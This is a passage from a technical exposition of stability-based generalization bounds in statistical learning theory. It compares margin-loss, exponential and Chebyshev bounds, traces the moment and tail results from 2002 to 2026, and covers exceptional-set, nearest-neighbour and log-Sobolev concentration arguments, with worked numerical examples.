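For classifiers there is a repair, provided that they compute a real number f(x) and predict its sign, as support vector machines do. With labels y equal to 1 or −1, the product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide margin. Bousquet and Elisseeff replace the 0–1 loss with a loss that depends on a chosen width w:

- 1 if y·f(x) ≤ 0,
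- 1 − y·f(x)/w if y·f(x) lies between 0 and w,
- 0 if y·f(x) ≥ w.

This margin loss has no jump, and its slope is at most 1/w. If deleting an example changes f(x) by at most η at every point x, the uniform stability of the margin loss is at most η/w. The margin loss is also never smaller than the 0–1 loss. So the probability of a wrong label is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

R_loo,w + η/w + (4nη/w + 1)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

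where R_loo,w is the leave-one-out error under the margin loss. The repair works in one direction only. It gives an upper limit on the error rate, but it does not show that the ordinary leave-one-out error, the plain share of mistakes, is close to that rate.

Increasing the margin w reduces the deviation but increases R_loo,w, because correct predictions close to zero then count as partial errors. For a support vector classifier without an intercept term, κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000 give η ≤ 0.0005. At δ = 0.05, the deviation is 0.26 for w = 1 and 2.5 for w = 0.1.

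The width has to be fixed before seeing the data. To allow a choice afterwards, Bousquet and Elisseeff make the bound hold simultaneously for a sequence of widths that starts at some maximum W and shrinks by a factor of e at each step. This multiplies η by e and adds √(2 ln ln(eW/w)) to √ln(1/δ), though their proof gives the slightly larger √ln(2/δ) in place of √ln(1/δ). Even when the best width is the maximum, w = W = 1, the deviation in the example rises from 0.26 to 0.75.

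### Support vector regression with ten thousand examples

In support vector regression, the loss is zero for errors up to a tolerance and equals the excess for larger errors, so σ = 1. With κ = 1, responses between 0 and B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, we get β ≤ 0.0005 and therefore 4nβ ≤ 20.

The value of M is less clear. Bousquet and Elisseeff use κ√(B/λ), or about 3.16. This bounds the size of the predictions, but the error also depends on the response, so the loss can reach 4.16. Rosasco and Poggio include the missing term. Clipping the predictions to [0, 1] reduces M to 1 and cannot increase β, because it never moves two predictions further apart. The table compares the exponential bound with the Chebyshev bound from hypothesis stability, using β₁ ≤ β.

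| M | Bound | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 (as published) | Exponential | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 3.16 (as published) | Chebyshev | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.3 |
| 4.16 (corrected) | Exponential | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4.16 (corrected) | Chebyshev | 0.27 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| 1 (clipped) | Exponential | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1 (clipped) | Chebyshev | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.2 |

At δ = 0.001 the exponential bound is far tighter in every case. At δ = 0.1 the Chebyshev bound is tighter with the published M, and with clipped predictions it stays tighter down to a δ of about 0.017. The comparison slightly favours the exponential bound, because its figures are one-sided and Chebyshev's are two-sided.

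The exponential bound grows more slowly in 1/δ than Chebyshev's bound, but it starts from a wider scale, so it is tighter only when δ is small enough. With clipped predictions, expanding the square directly shows that the root mean square of R − R_loo is at most 0.039. McDiarmid's inequality gives the same quantity a sub-Gaussian scale of (4nβ + M)/(2√n) = 0.105, which is larger because it allows for the worst possible effect of every one of the 10,000 examples.

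Both bounds depend only on n, M, β and δ, so an analyst can calculate them before seeing any data and use the smaller one without lowering the confidence level. For a single model at the 5 per cent level, the smaller bound may well be Chebyshev's. If the analyst picks the best of a thousand models, the bound for each model must hold with failure probability 0.00005. With clipped predictions, the exponential bound is then 0.47 and Chebyshev's is 5.6.

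The Chebyshev bound also has an advantage when the penalty weakens as the sample grows, because its deviation tends to zero whenever β does, however slowly. With clipped predictions, λ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential bound is about 2.5 for every large n, while the Chebyshev bound is 0.55 for ten thousand examples and 0.055 for a hundred million. The exponential bound stays large because applying McDiarmid's inequality to R − R_loo as a whole introduces an extra factor of √n, which later proofs remove.

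## The exact tail under uniform stability

The stability term of the 2002 bound is of order γ√(n·ln(1/δ)), where γ is the uniform stability under replacement, but the expected gap between risk and empirical error is at most γ. By symmetry, the expected risk equals the expected loss at Zᵢ of a predictor trained with a new example in place of Zᵢ, and putting Zᵢ back into the training sample changes that loss by at most γ.

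Because of the extra factor √n, the 2002 bound stops shrinking with n when γ is about M/√n. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, note that regularized learning and gradient descent reach their best expected risk on standard convex problems at this level of stability. (Gradient descent lowers the training loss in many small steps, and Hardt, Recht and Singer proved its uniform stability for smooth convex losses in 2016.)

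Between 2018 and 2026, a series of papers brought the bound down to the order

γ·ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

Lower bounds from 2026 show that uniform stability alone cannot give a smaller order.

### Sampling error and interaction

The newer proofs start by splitting the gap into two parts. Let Sⁱ again be the sample with an independent copy Zᵢ′ in place of Zᵢ, and define

gᵢ(S) = E[R(Sⁱ) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), Zᵢ) | S],

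where the expectation averages over Zᵢ′. This is the difference between risk and loss at Zᵢ for a predictor that has not seen Zᵢ. If the other examples are held fixed, gᵢ has mean zero, because Zᵢ is then a fresh test example. Changing another example Zⱼ moves the risk and the loss by at most γ each, so it moves gᵢ by at most 2γ. Bousquet and colleagues showed that R − R_emp differs from the average of g₁, …, gₙ by at most 2γ on every sample.

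Let f(z) be the loss at z averaged over all possible training samples. The conditional mean of gᵢ given Zᵢ is E[f(Z)] − f(Zᵢ). The average of these conditional means over i is the sampling error of one fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). This bound does not depend on the algorithm's stability.

The remaining term is the interaction part, hᵢ = gᵢ − E[gᵢ | Zᵢ], which describes how the loss at Zᵢ depends on the other examples in the sample. It is doubly centred, meaning it has mean zero both when Zᵢ is fixed and the other examples vary, and when the others are fixed and Zᵢ varies.

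Each hᵢ depends on n−1 other examples, each of which can change it by up to 2γ, so its typical size can be of order γ√n. If h₁, …, hₙ all rose and fell together, their average would be just as large. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the 2002 argument would give the same bound even if all n interaction terms were the same random variable.

In fact the terms are almost uncorrelated. For i ≠ j, write hᵢʲ for the value of hᵢ after an independent copy has taken the place of Zⱼ, and expand

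E[(hᵢ − hᵢʲ)(hⱼ − hⱼⁱ)].

Three of the four products have mean zero, because one factor averages to zero over an example that the other does not involve. E[hᵢhⱼ] therefore equals the mean of the fourth, the product of the two brackets. Both brackets are at most 2γ in absolute value, so |E[hᵢhⱼ]| ≤ 4γ². The squares E[hᵢ²] are at most 2nγ² by the Efron–Stein inequality, and there are only n of them among the n² products, so the mean square of the average interaction is at most 6γ². The terms have size γ√n, but they are almost uncorrelated, so averaging n of them removes the factor √n and leaves size γ.

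Feldman and Vondrak were the first to use an argument of this kind. They proved that

E[(R − R_emp)²] ≤ 16γ² + 2M²/n.

Expanding the square directly bounds the second moment by M²/(2n) + 3Mγ, which is linear in γ. For n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and M = 1, this bound is 0.030, while the sharper bound is 0.0018, which makes Chebyshev's bound about four times narrower at every δ.

### Exponential bounds from 2018 to 2020

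The same 2018 paper contains an exponential bound. With probability at least 1−δ,

R − R_emp ≤ 8√((2γM + M²/n)·ln(8/δ)).

The proof uses about 1/δ independent training samples. A gap that occurs with probability δ is likely to appear in at least one of them, so it is enough to bound the expected largest gap. The proof then picks one of the samples at random, with probabilities that increase exponentially with the gap. The steeper the increase, the closer the chosen gap is to the largest one. But the increase must be slow enough that replacing a single training example hardly affects the choice, because the chosen gap is then small on average, as it is for a single sample.

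The selection rule comes from differential privacy, the study of randomized algorithms whose output probabilities hardly depend on any single record. With M = 1, let ε limit the relative change in the selection probabilities when one example is replaced. The chosen gap is at most about ε + γ on average, and the largest gap exceeds it by at most about (γ + 1/n)·ln(1/δ)/ε. The best ε makes the two terms containing ε equal, which produces the square root in the bound.

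A year later, Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, gave a much shorter proof of a bound of the same order. They hold all but n′ examples fixed and apply McDiarmid's inequality to the rest. Apart from the logarithm, this bounds the gap on those n′ examples by γ√n′ + M/√n′. The gap on the whole sample is an average of such partial gaps, so the same bound holds for it. The bound is smallest at n′ = M/γ, where it equals 2√(γM). For γ = 0.01 and M = 1, n′ is 100 and the bound is 0.2.

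They then improved on this by repetition. Once most examples are fixed, uniform stability confines the loss at a given point to a narrower range for most values of the others. Subtracting the mean and cutting off the rare values outside this range leaves a function with a smaller M, to which the same step applies again. About ln n rounds lead to a bound of order

γ·ln n·ln(n/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n).

When γ is of order M/√n, this bound shrinks almost as fast as the sampling error of a fixed predictor. It was the first nearly optimal high-probability guarantee for regularized convex learning and for gradient descent with many passes over the data.

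Bousquet and colleagues used moments instead of truncation, which shortened the proof and reduced the stability term to γ·ln n·ln(1/δ). They group the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on until one block contains all n. Starting from gᵢ, they average out the partner of Zᵢ, then the other pair in its block of four, continuing until the result depends only on Zᵢ. The step that averages out m examples changes gᵢ by an amount whose p-th moment norm is of order γ√(pm). Once everything outside a block of m examples is fixed, the changes within it are independent and have mean zero, so summing them contributes another factor √(pm) and gives a norm of order γpm. There are n/m blocks, so each step contributes order γpn, whatever m is.

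The linear growth in p thus comes from multiplying two factors of √p, one from the size of the individual terms and one from their sum. The factor ln n appears because there are log₂ n steps and the triangle inequality adds their contributions as if they were all largest on the same samples. The second moment has no ln n factor, so Bousquet and colleagues hoped it could be removed for higher moments too.

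### Removing the factor ln n

In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that the p-th moment norm of the average interaction is at most 32pγ for every p ≥ 2. At n = 10,000, the constants in the 2020 theorem give a bound of about 475pγ.

Their proof first treats the case in which every example is a fair coin flip εᵢ, equal to 1 or −1. Double centring then forces hᵢ to have the form εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other flips. It is enough to show that the expectation of exp(t·|Σhᵢ|) stays below a fixed constant when t is a small constant divided by nγ. Up to a factor that McDiarmid's inequality controls, the problem reduces to bounding the expectation of the product

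(1 + ε₁a₁)(1 + ε₂a₂)···(1 + εₙaₙ),

where each aᵢ is a small multiple of qᵢ. If the aᵢ were constants, this expectation would be exactly 1. They are not, because each aᵢ depends on the other flips.

The new idea is to interpret the expectation as the expected number of fixed points of a random map. Independent numbers u₁, …, uₙ, drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], define this map on the 2ⁿ possible sequences of flips. It sends x to the sequence whose i-th entry is 1 if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise. The probability that x maps to itself is the product of the factors (1 + xᵢaᵢ(x))/2. The sum of these probabilities over all x is the expected number of fixed points, and it equals the expectation of the product above.

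Suppose x is a fixed point and y differs from it in s places. For y to be a fixed point too, uᵢ must fall between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y) at each of those places. By stability, these two values are within about 2cs/n of each other, where c is the small constant in t, so y is a fixed point with probability roughly (2cs/n)^s. There are at most (en/s)^s such sequences y, so the expected number of fixed points among them is at most about (2ec)^s. Since n and s cancel inside the bracket, summing over s gives a convergent geometric series. A fixed point therefore has, on average, a bounded number of other fixed points, regardless of n. This single count replaces the log₂ n separate steps of the earlier proof.

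To get from coin flips to arbitrary data, the proof pairs every example with an independent copy and lets a coin flip decide which of the two enters the sample. Once the pairs are fixed, only the flips are random. Together with the sampling part and the moment-growth rule, this gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

|R − R_emp| ≤ e·(33γq + M√(2q/n)), where q = ln(e²/δ).

In November Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, gave a second proof by a different method, which also covers vector-valued quantities such as gradients. For bounded losses it yields

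|R − R_emp| ≤ 84γq + 2√(qV/n) + 4Mq/n,

where V is the variance of the trained predictor's loss on a fresh example. Since V ≤ R(M − R), the sampling terms are much smaller for a predictor with low risk. If replacing some examples has less effect than replacing others, the root mean square of the separate limits can take the place of γ. For randomized algorithms, it is enough that the change in loss has a small mean square over the algorithm's random choices, and the bound then applies to the root mean square of the gap over those choices.

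### Why the stability term grows linearly in ln(1/δ)

A second moment of order γ² would allow a normal-shaped tail and a stability term of order γ√ln(1/δ). Bousquet and colleagues ruled this out for the interaction terms taken on their own. Suppose the examples are coin flips εᵢ = ±1 with sum T, and hᵢ is γεᵢ times the sum of the other flips. The interaction terms then add up to γ(T² − n). With a probability that falls exponentially in p, T² is of order np, so the average interaction is of order γp.

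These terms cannot come from a learning algorithm with a bounded loss, because a single hᵢ can be as large as nγ, which is 100 in the running example, where the loss never exceeds 1. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, explains why cutting the values off at M does not help. For a predictor whose output is proportional to γT, the cut-off takes effect once p reaches M²/(γ²n), the same point at which γp would begin to exceed the sampling term M√(p/n). In 2020, Liu and Lu found a bounded-loss algorithm with a gap of order γ + M/√n, but only with constant probability, so their example does not show how the gap depends on δ.

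For a given p, Dewasurendra's solution uses a very large number of independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct prediction is always 0 and the loss is the absolute error, so the loss of a nonnegative prediction equals the prediction itself.

1. For every feature, the algorithm adds up the n training values. The total is usually close to zero. It reaches n/4, which means that at least 5/8 of the values equal 1, with a probability of at most exp(−n/32).
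2. There are so many features that, with probability of order exp(−p/2), one of them reaches this total by chance.
3. A feature has weight zero until its total comes within p/8 of the threshold. From there the weight rises steadily to γp/16. Replacing one training example changes each total by at most 2 and each weight by at most γ, however many features there are.
4. If a single feature has a nonzero weight a, the algorithm predicts M/2 − a/4 where that feature equals 1 and M/2 + a/4 where it equals −1.

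On fresh examples both values of the feature are equally likely, so the risk is M/2. In the training sample at least 5/8 of the values equal 1, so the empirical error is at least a/16 below the risk. At full weight, the gap is therefore at least γp/256. If several features have nonzero weights, the prediction depends on the largest weights rather than their sum, so it stays between 0 and M as long as p ≤ M/γ.

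The linear dependence on p comes from the shape of the binomial distribution far from its centre. Near the centre, the probabilities follow a bell curve, but around 5n/8 ones, each additional 1 among the training values lowers the probability by a roughly constant factor. Each additional 1 also adds γ to the weight, so the probability of a weight of γr falls exponentially in r.

The full construction includes separate groups of features for p = 16, 64, 256 and so on, along with two simpler components that supply the sampling term and a gap of order γ at moderate δ. A single algorithm then satisfies

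P(R − R_emp ≥ c·min{M, γp + M√(p/n)}) ≥ exp(−p)

for every p from 1 up to a constant fraction of n. With p = ln(1/δ), this matches the upper bound up to constants.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen reach the same order in their November paper with a different construction that works for every p ≥ 1 and gives the explicit constant c = 1/256. They set the threshold at three quarters of the training values and use the same increasing weight for every p. Each additional 1 above the threshold adds γ/2 to the weight, up to a limit of M/8, and reduces the probability by a factor of at most 8 over the range they need.

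Under uniform stability alone, the stability term must therefore be linear in ln(1/δ). The 2018 bound contains only √ln(1/δ), which is consistent with this because the gap never exceeds M and min{M, γp} is at most √(Mγp). So up to constants, the 2018 bound is never smaller than the optimal one.

Both constructions are artificial. With n = 10,000, Dewasurendra's algorithm needs more than 10¹³⁰ features, although Dewasurendra does not claim that every such example must be this large. A particular algorithm may well have a lighter tail, but proving this requires using something besides γ and M, such as the curvature of the loss or the distribution of the data.

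### The leave-one-out error

Under uniform deletion stability β, the empirical and leave-one-out errors differ by at most β on every sample, and γ ≤ 2β. The August bound therefore gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

|R − R_loo| ≤ β + e·(66βq + M√(2q/n)).

The stability term is now of order β·ln(1/δ) instead of β√(n·ln(1/δ)).

One can also skip the empirical error altogether. Bousquet and colleagues suggest this for algorithms that fit their training data perfectly, whose empirical error is always zero. Take gᵢ = R(S∖i) − ℓ(A(S∖i), Zᵢ). With the other examples fixed, its mean is zero, and no substitute for Zᵢ is needed. Replacing another example moves gᵢ by at most 4β, if β also covers deletions from samples of size n−1. The average of the gᵢ differs from R − R_loo only by the average change in risk under deletion, which is at most β. The moment theorem then gives

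‖R − R_loo‖_p ≤ (64p + 1)β + M√(2p/n).

The order is the same as before, but the argument uses stability only at test points outside the training set. An algorithm that memorizes its training examples could in principle qualify, though Bousquet and colleagues note that nobody had yet proved useful stability of this kind for realistic algorithms. They also mention hypothesis stability as a possible extension, but the hash rule shows that hypothesis stability alone cannot give such a tail.

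The linear growth in ln(1/δ) is also unavoidable for the leave-one-out error. If the algorithm in the November construction applies the same rule and threshold to samples of n−1 examples, deleting an example changes the loss by at most 5γ/8 at every point. The leave-one-out error is then within 5γ/8 of the empirical error, and a gap of order γ·ln(1/δ) exceeds this difference once δ is small enough.

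### Orders and constants for ten thousand examples

The table compares the bounds on R − R_emp for n = 10,000, γ = 0.01, M = 1 and δ = 0.001. The third column drops all constants and, in every row except the last, omits a sampling term of about 0.03. The last column gives the complete bound with the constants from the theorems.

| Bound | Stability term | Order | Complete bound |
|---|---|---|---|
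| 2002 | γ√(n·ln(1/δ)) | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 2018 | √(γM·ln(1/δ)) | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| 2019 | γ·ln n·ln(n/δ) | 1.5 | constant not given |
| 2020 | γ·ln n·ln(1/δ) | 0.64 | 115 |
| August 2026 | γ·ln(1/δ) | 0.07 | 8.1 |
| Chebyshev with the 2018 second moment | √((γ² + M²/n)/δ) | 0.45 | 1.3 |

Ignoring constant factors, the 2026 bound is by far the best. The 2019 and 2020 bounds are worse than the 2018 bound at this sample size because ln n is about 9. With γ = M/√n and δ = 0.001, the 2020 order is smaller than the 2018 order only when n exceeds about two million.

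With constants included, every bound in the table exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous. The August 2026 bound is 8.1, more than twice the 2002 bound, and the November version is 7.5. Chebyshev's bound is the smallest. At δ = 0.05 it falls to 0.19, which is informative, while the August bound is still 4.6.

The newer bounds improve as the sample grows. If γ = M/√n and δ = 0.001, the 2002 bound stays at about 3.7 for every n. The August bound becomes tighter than the 2002 bound at about 47,000 examples and drops below 1 at about 660,000. It is tighter than Chebyshev's bound with the 2018 second moment only when δ is below about 0.00001, whatever the sample size.

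The same pattern holds for the leave-one-out error in kernel learning with clipped predictions and λ = 1/√n, where the 2002 bound stayed near 2.5 at δ = 0.05. With a hundred million examples, the August bound gives 0.046, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.055 with the old second moment and 0.002 with the new one. At ordinary confidence levels, the improved second moment tightens the bound more than the improved tail does.

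The constants in the lower bounds are equally loose. In the setting of the table, the November theorem guarantees that some algorithm has a gap of at least 0.0004 with probability 0.001, but a fixed predictor with coin-flip losses reaches about 0.015 with the same probability. The order of the worst-case tail is known, but for ten thousand examples its size could be anywhere between 0.015 and 1.

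## Exponential bounds when instability is rare, local or smooth

Uniform stability fails under the 0–1 loss for every classifier whose predictions depend on the data, and the bounded differences argument fails even for regularized regression when responses are unbounded. Many of these algorithms still have leave-one-out errors with exponential tails, because large changes occur only on extremely unlikely samples, large changes affect few test points at a time, or the loss varies smoothly with the data and the data have light tails.

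### Large changes on an exceptional set of samples

Suppose an algorithm chooses from 100 fixed classifiers the one with the fewest training errors. Kutin and Niyogi point out that the uniform stability of such an algorithm does not shrink as n grows, because on some samples two classifiers are almost tied and replacing one example changes which is chosen. But if the best classifier's risk is at least 0.1 lower than every other classifier's, near-ties are very rare. Replacing an example changes the best classifier's lead over another, measured in training error rate, by at most 2/n, so the choice can change only if some lead is 2/n or less. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most 99·exp(−n(0.1 − 2/n)²/2), which is about 2·10⁻²⁰ for n = 10,000.

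Kutin and Niyogi define weak hypothesis stability to cover such cases. An algorithm has this property with parameters (γ, η) if, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the sample and a new example, replacing one example in the sample with the new one changes the loss by at most γ at every test point. In the example above, γ = 0 and η = 2·10⁻²⁰.

Their extension of McDiarmid's inequality applies to any function F of n independent examples. Suppose that replacing an example changes F by at most λ/n, except with probability exp(−Kn), and never by more than a constant b. For large n and for deviations τ below a constant that depends on b, λ and K,

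P(|F − E[F]| ≥ τ) ≤ 4·exp(−nτ²/(40λ²)).

McDiarmid's inequality has 2 in place of 1/40 in the exponent, so the extension gives a deviation about nine times as large. For an algorithm with weak hypothesis stability (λ/n, exp(−Kn)), Kutin and Niyogi derive

P(|R − R_emp| > τ) ≤ 4·exp(−nτ²/(160(2λ + M)²)).

For the 100 classifiers, with λ = 0, M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the deviation is 0.26. This theorem is unnecessary for a finite class, since applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 100 classifiers at once gives 0.02.

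The argument also works for the leave-one-out error. As under uniform stability, replacing an example changes R − R_loo by at most 2γ + M/n, ignoring the difference between sample sizes n and n−1. The probability of an exception is now at most nη, because the change involves n trained predictors and each may be an exception. If η falls exponentially with n, so does nη.

Weak hypothesis stability still requires the loss to be stable at every test point at once. Suppose that numbers below an unknown cut-off have a negative label and the others a positive one. A threshold learner predicts with a cut-off of its own, which it places between the closest examples of the two kinds at a position that depends on the average of the sample. Almost every replacement moves this cut-off slightly, so the predicted label of some point changes. For such learners Kutin and Niyogi introduce training stability,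 which combines two weaker conditions:

- The loss at a fresh point changes by at most γ when that point replaces a training example, except with probability η.
- The average loss on the other n−1 training examples changes by at most γ under a replacement, except with probability η.

With γ = λ/n and η = exp(−Kn), training stability gives an exponential bound with exponent nτ²/(1440(λ + M)²). For λ = M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the deviation is 1.6, which is vacuous.

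The exponential condition on η is also harder to meet than their paper suggests. They show that when labels have no noise and the algorithm makes no training errors, the smallest η that satisfies the first condition with γ = 0 is exactly the expected risk. They conclude that η falls exponentially for every class of finite VC dimension. This can't be right, because the threshold learner's expected risk is of order 1/n when the numbers are uniform on [0, 1] and the true cut-off is 1/2.

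### The exceptional probability is part of the failure probability

The hash rule shows that a tail of exp(−cn) requires η itself to fall exponentially in n. Replacing an example changes the rule's risk with probability η = 2q(1−q), and the risk is 1 with probability q, which is more than η/2. A bound that allows exceptions to stability with probability η therefore cannot have a tail much below η.

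The maximum-margin classifier does not meet this requirement in general. It separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and only the support points, which lie on the edge of the gap, determine its position. Kutin and Niyogi prove that it has weak hypothesis stability with γ = 0 and η = 2E|T|/(n+1), where |T| is the number of support points among n+1 examples. With 50 support points on average and n = 10,000, η is about 0.01. Replacing an example then leaves the classifier unchanged 99 per cent of the time, but their exponential bound still does not apply.

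Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, give a general form of the inequality that shows the role of η explicitly. Here η is the probability of a sample on which some replacement would change F by more than c. If F lies between −M and M, then

P(|F − E[F]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−ε²/(8nc²)) + 2Mnη/c.

The second term does not depend on ε, so allowing a larger deviation does not reduce it. For example, suppose n = 10,000, M = 1 and c = 5/n, which is the largest change in R − R_loo when β = 1/n. If δ = 0.001 is split equally between the two terms, η can be at most about 10⁻¹¹, and the deviation is 0.41.

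The factor n/c in front of η is avoidable under a somewhat stronger condition. Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, assumes a set of good samples such that F differs by at most kc between any two of them that differ in k examples. This is stronger than limiting single replacements, because the path from one good sample to another may lead through bad ones. Let η be the probability of a bad sample and m the mean of F over the good ones. Then

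P(F − m ≥ ε) ≤ η + exp(−2(ε − ηnc)²/(nc²)) for ε ≥ ηnc.

The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to a function F̄ that equals F on good samples and has bounded differences c on all samples. For any sample x, F̄(x) is the smallest value of F(y) + c·d(x, y) over all good samples y, where d(x, y) is the number of examples in which x and y differ. The mean of F̄ exceeds m by at most ηnc. The bound refers to m instead of E[F] because the proof does not use the values of F on bad samples, which may even be infinite.

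For F = R − R_loo, the two means differ by at most 2ηM. So for δ > η, with probability at least 1−δ,

R ≤ R_loo + β_err + η(2M + nc) + c·√(n·ln(1/(δ−η))/2).

In the running example, η = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001 give a bound of 0.094, compared with 0.093 for η = 0. The bound barely changes until δ comes close to η, and there is no bound for δ ≤ η.

Rakhlin and colleagues also derive an exponential bound from moments. They start from the variance. On good samples every replacement changes F by at most c, and on the others by at most 2M, so the Efron–Stein inequality gives Var F ≤ n(c² + 4M²η)/2. This leads only to a polynomial bound. The inequality of Boucheron and co-authors extends the argument to every p ≥ 2, and for the upward deviations of F it gives

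‖(F − E[F])₊‖_p ≤ √(2κpn)·(c + 2M·η^(1/p)), with κ ≈ 1.271.

The published tail bound omits a factor (2κ)^(p/2) from the term with η, but this does not affect the rates. A high moment gives great weight to rare events, since η^(1/p) approaches 1 as p grows. With p = ln(1/δ) and η = δ, η^(1/p) equals 1/e, and the bound is useless. Reducing the second term to the size of the first requires η = δ^(ln(2M/c)), which is about 10⁻²⁵ in the running example. This is stricter than 10⁻¹¹, but the asymptotic rates hardly differ. If c is of order 1/n and η = exp(−n^θ) with θ ≤ 1, both derivations give a tail of about exp(−n^θ) at every fixed deviation, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the power of n.

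### Local rules and the geometry of neighbours

A k-local rule predicts the label of a point from the point itself, its k nearest training points and their labels. Such a rule can be unstable on rare samples. Under the single-nearest-neighbour rule, if 9,999 of 10,000 training points lie in a remote corner, the remaining one may determine the predicted label for most of the population. The risk therefore does not have small bounded differences. Devroye and Wagner still proved an exponential bound, because no point can be among the nearest neighbours of many sample points.

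In the plane, a point x can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. If x is the nearest neighbour of both a and b, then a and b are at least as far from each other as either is from x. The side ab is then the longest side of the triangle, so the angle at x is at least 60 degrees, and at most six such points fit around x. On a line the limit is two. Devroye and Wagner note that no general formula is known for N_d, the limit in d dimensions, but that N_d ≤ 3^d − 1. If points can repeat and ties are broken at random, each point is among the k nearest neighbours of at most k(N_d + 2) others.

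The leave-one-out error therefore has bounded differences. Replacing a training point can change the loss at that point, at most k(N_d + 2) losses because the old point is removed, and at most k(N_d + 2) because the new one is added. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that R_loo is close to its mean, but it does not show the same for the risk R. Ten years before McDiarmid, Devroye and Wagner compared R_loo and R directly, using m extra "ghost" examples that come from the same distribution as the sample and exist only in the proof.

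1. Test the trained predictor on the ghosts. By Hoeffding's inequality, its share of errors is close to the risk.
2. Let each ghost also use the other ghosts as neighbours. This can change the prediction only if another ghost is among its k nearest points.
3. Predict each of the n+m points from all the others. The n+m points are interchangeable, so the ghosts are a random selection from them. The error rates among the ghosts and among the original examples are therefore both close to the overall rate.
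4. Remove the ghosts. The error rate among the original examples becomes the leave-one-out error.

In steps 2 and 4, the geometric limit ensures that m ghosts affect at most mk(N_d + 2) predictions. Devroye and Wagner choose m = nε/(6k(N_d + 2)), so that this is at most a share ε/6 of n. Since m is still proportional to n, the sampling errors remain exponentially unlikely. The result, for every k-local rule with k ≤ n−1 and every distribution, is

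P(|R_loo − R| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−nε²/18) + 6·exp(−nε³/(108k(N_d + 2))).

The second term is always larger for ε ≤ 1. It contains ε³ because the m in the Hoeffding exponent mε²/18 itself contains a factor of ε. The deviation therefore shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

The constants are large. The table shows how many examples each bound requires for a deviation of 0.1 with five nearest neighbours in the plane. The Chebyshev column uses the bound from hypothesis stability for two classes.

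| δ | Chebyshev | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 21 million |
| 0.001 | 1.1 million | 38 million |
| 0.000001 | 1.1 billion | 67 million |

The exponential bound needs fewer examples than the Chebyshev bound only when δ is below about 0.00002. In ten dimensions, using the limit 3¹⁰ − 1 for N_d, the exponential bound needs about 7,400 times as many examples as in the plane. The Chebyshev bound does not depend on the dimension.

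Devroye and Wagner showed that an exponential bound for the holdout estimate, which trains on one part of the sample and tests on the rest, must depend on the dimension. They did not know whether the same is true for the leave-one-out error. Their holdout example uses a space with 2n dimensions. The origin has probability 1/n and label 1, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the 2n unit vectors, which have label 2. The unit vectors are √2 apart but only 1 away from the origin, so a single sample point at the origin is the nearest neighbour of every unit vector missing from the sample. The nearest-neighbour rule is then wrong for about 61 per cent of the population. If that point is in the test part, the holdout estimate is nearly zero, and the probability of this does not shrink with n when the test part is a fixed share of the sample. The leave-one-out error is still about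 61 per cent, because it counts an error for each unit vector that occurs exactly once in the sample, so the example does not settle whether a bound for it must depend on the dimension.

The proof requires the rule to be local. For potential function rules, in which distant training points can also influence a prediction, Devroye and Wagner obtained only a mean-square bound of order 1/√n in their second 1979 paper.

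Another approach is to smooth the error estimate. Lugosi and Pawlak (1994), in *On the posterior-probability estimate of the error rate of nonparametric classification rules*, study an estimate that averages estimated probabilities of error instead of counting errors. If a point's five nearest neighbours split three to two, for example, the point can contribute 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. For nearest-neighbour, kernel and histogram rules, they prove distribution-free properties of the variance, bound the bias and establish consistency. These results concern the first two moments, so they do not by themselves give an exponential tail bound.

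### Smooth dependence on light-tailed data

McDiarmid's inequality doesn't work for unbounded data because replacing an example can move it any distance. Avelin and Viitasaari (2022), in *Concentration inequalities for leave-one-out cross-validation*, instead consider how the loss responds to small movements of the data. In their October 2026 revision, they add a formalization of the main theorems, which AI agents wrote in the proof checker Lean under their supervision.

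Their assumption on the data is a logarithmic Sobolev inequality. For some constant s² and every smooth function f,

Ent(f(Z)²) ≤ 2s²·E[‖∇f(Z)‖²],

where Ent(Y) = E[Y ln Y] − E[Y]·ln E[Y] is the entropy of a nonnegative variable Y. The entropy is zero for a constant and positive otherwise. Under this inequality, a function can vary a lot over the data only if it is steep where data are likely to fall. For a normal variable, s² is the variance.

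The inequality leads to exponential moments through an argument due to Herbst. Suppose the gradient of F never exceeds L in length, and set f = exp(λF/2). The inequality becomes

Ent(exp(λF)) ≤ (λ²s²L²/2)·E[exp(λF)].

Dividing both sides by λ²·E[exp(λF)] turns the left-hand side into the derivative of ψ(λ)/λ, where ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λF)]. This derivative is therefore at most s²L²/2. Since ψ(λ)/λ tends to E[F] as λ tends to zero, integrating gives ψ(λ) ≤ λE[F] + λ²s²L²/2, so F is sub-Gaussian around its mean with scale sL. The same constant s² holds for a sample of n independent examples. For instance, the mean of n numbers has a gradient of length 1/√n, so its scale is s/√n.

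The condition on the algorithm is a bound on the gradient of the fitted loss with respect to all the training data:

‖∇ℓ(A(S), z)‖ ≤ a + b‖S‖,

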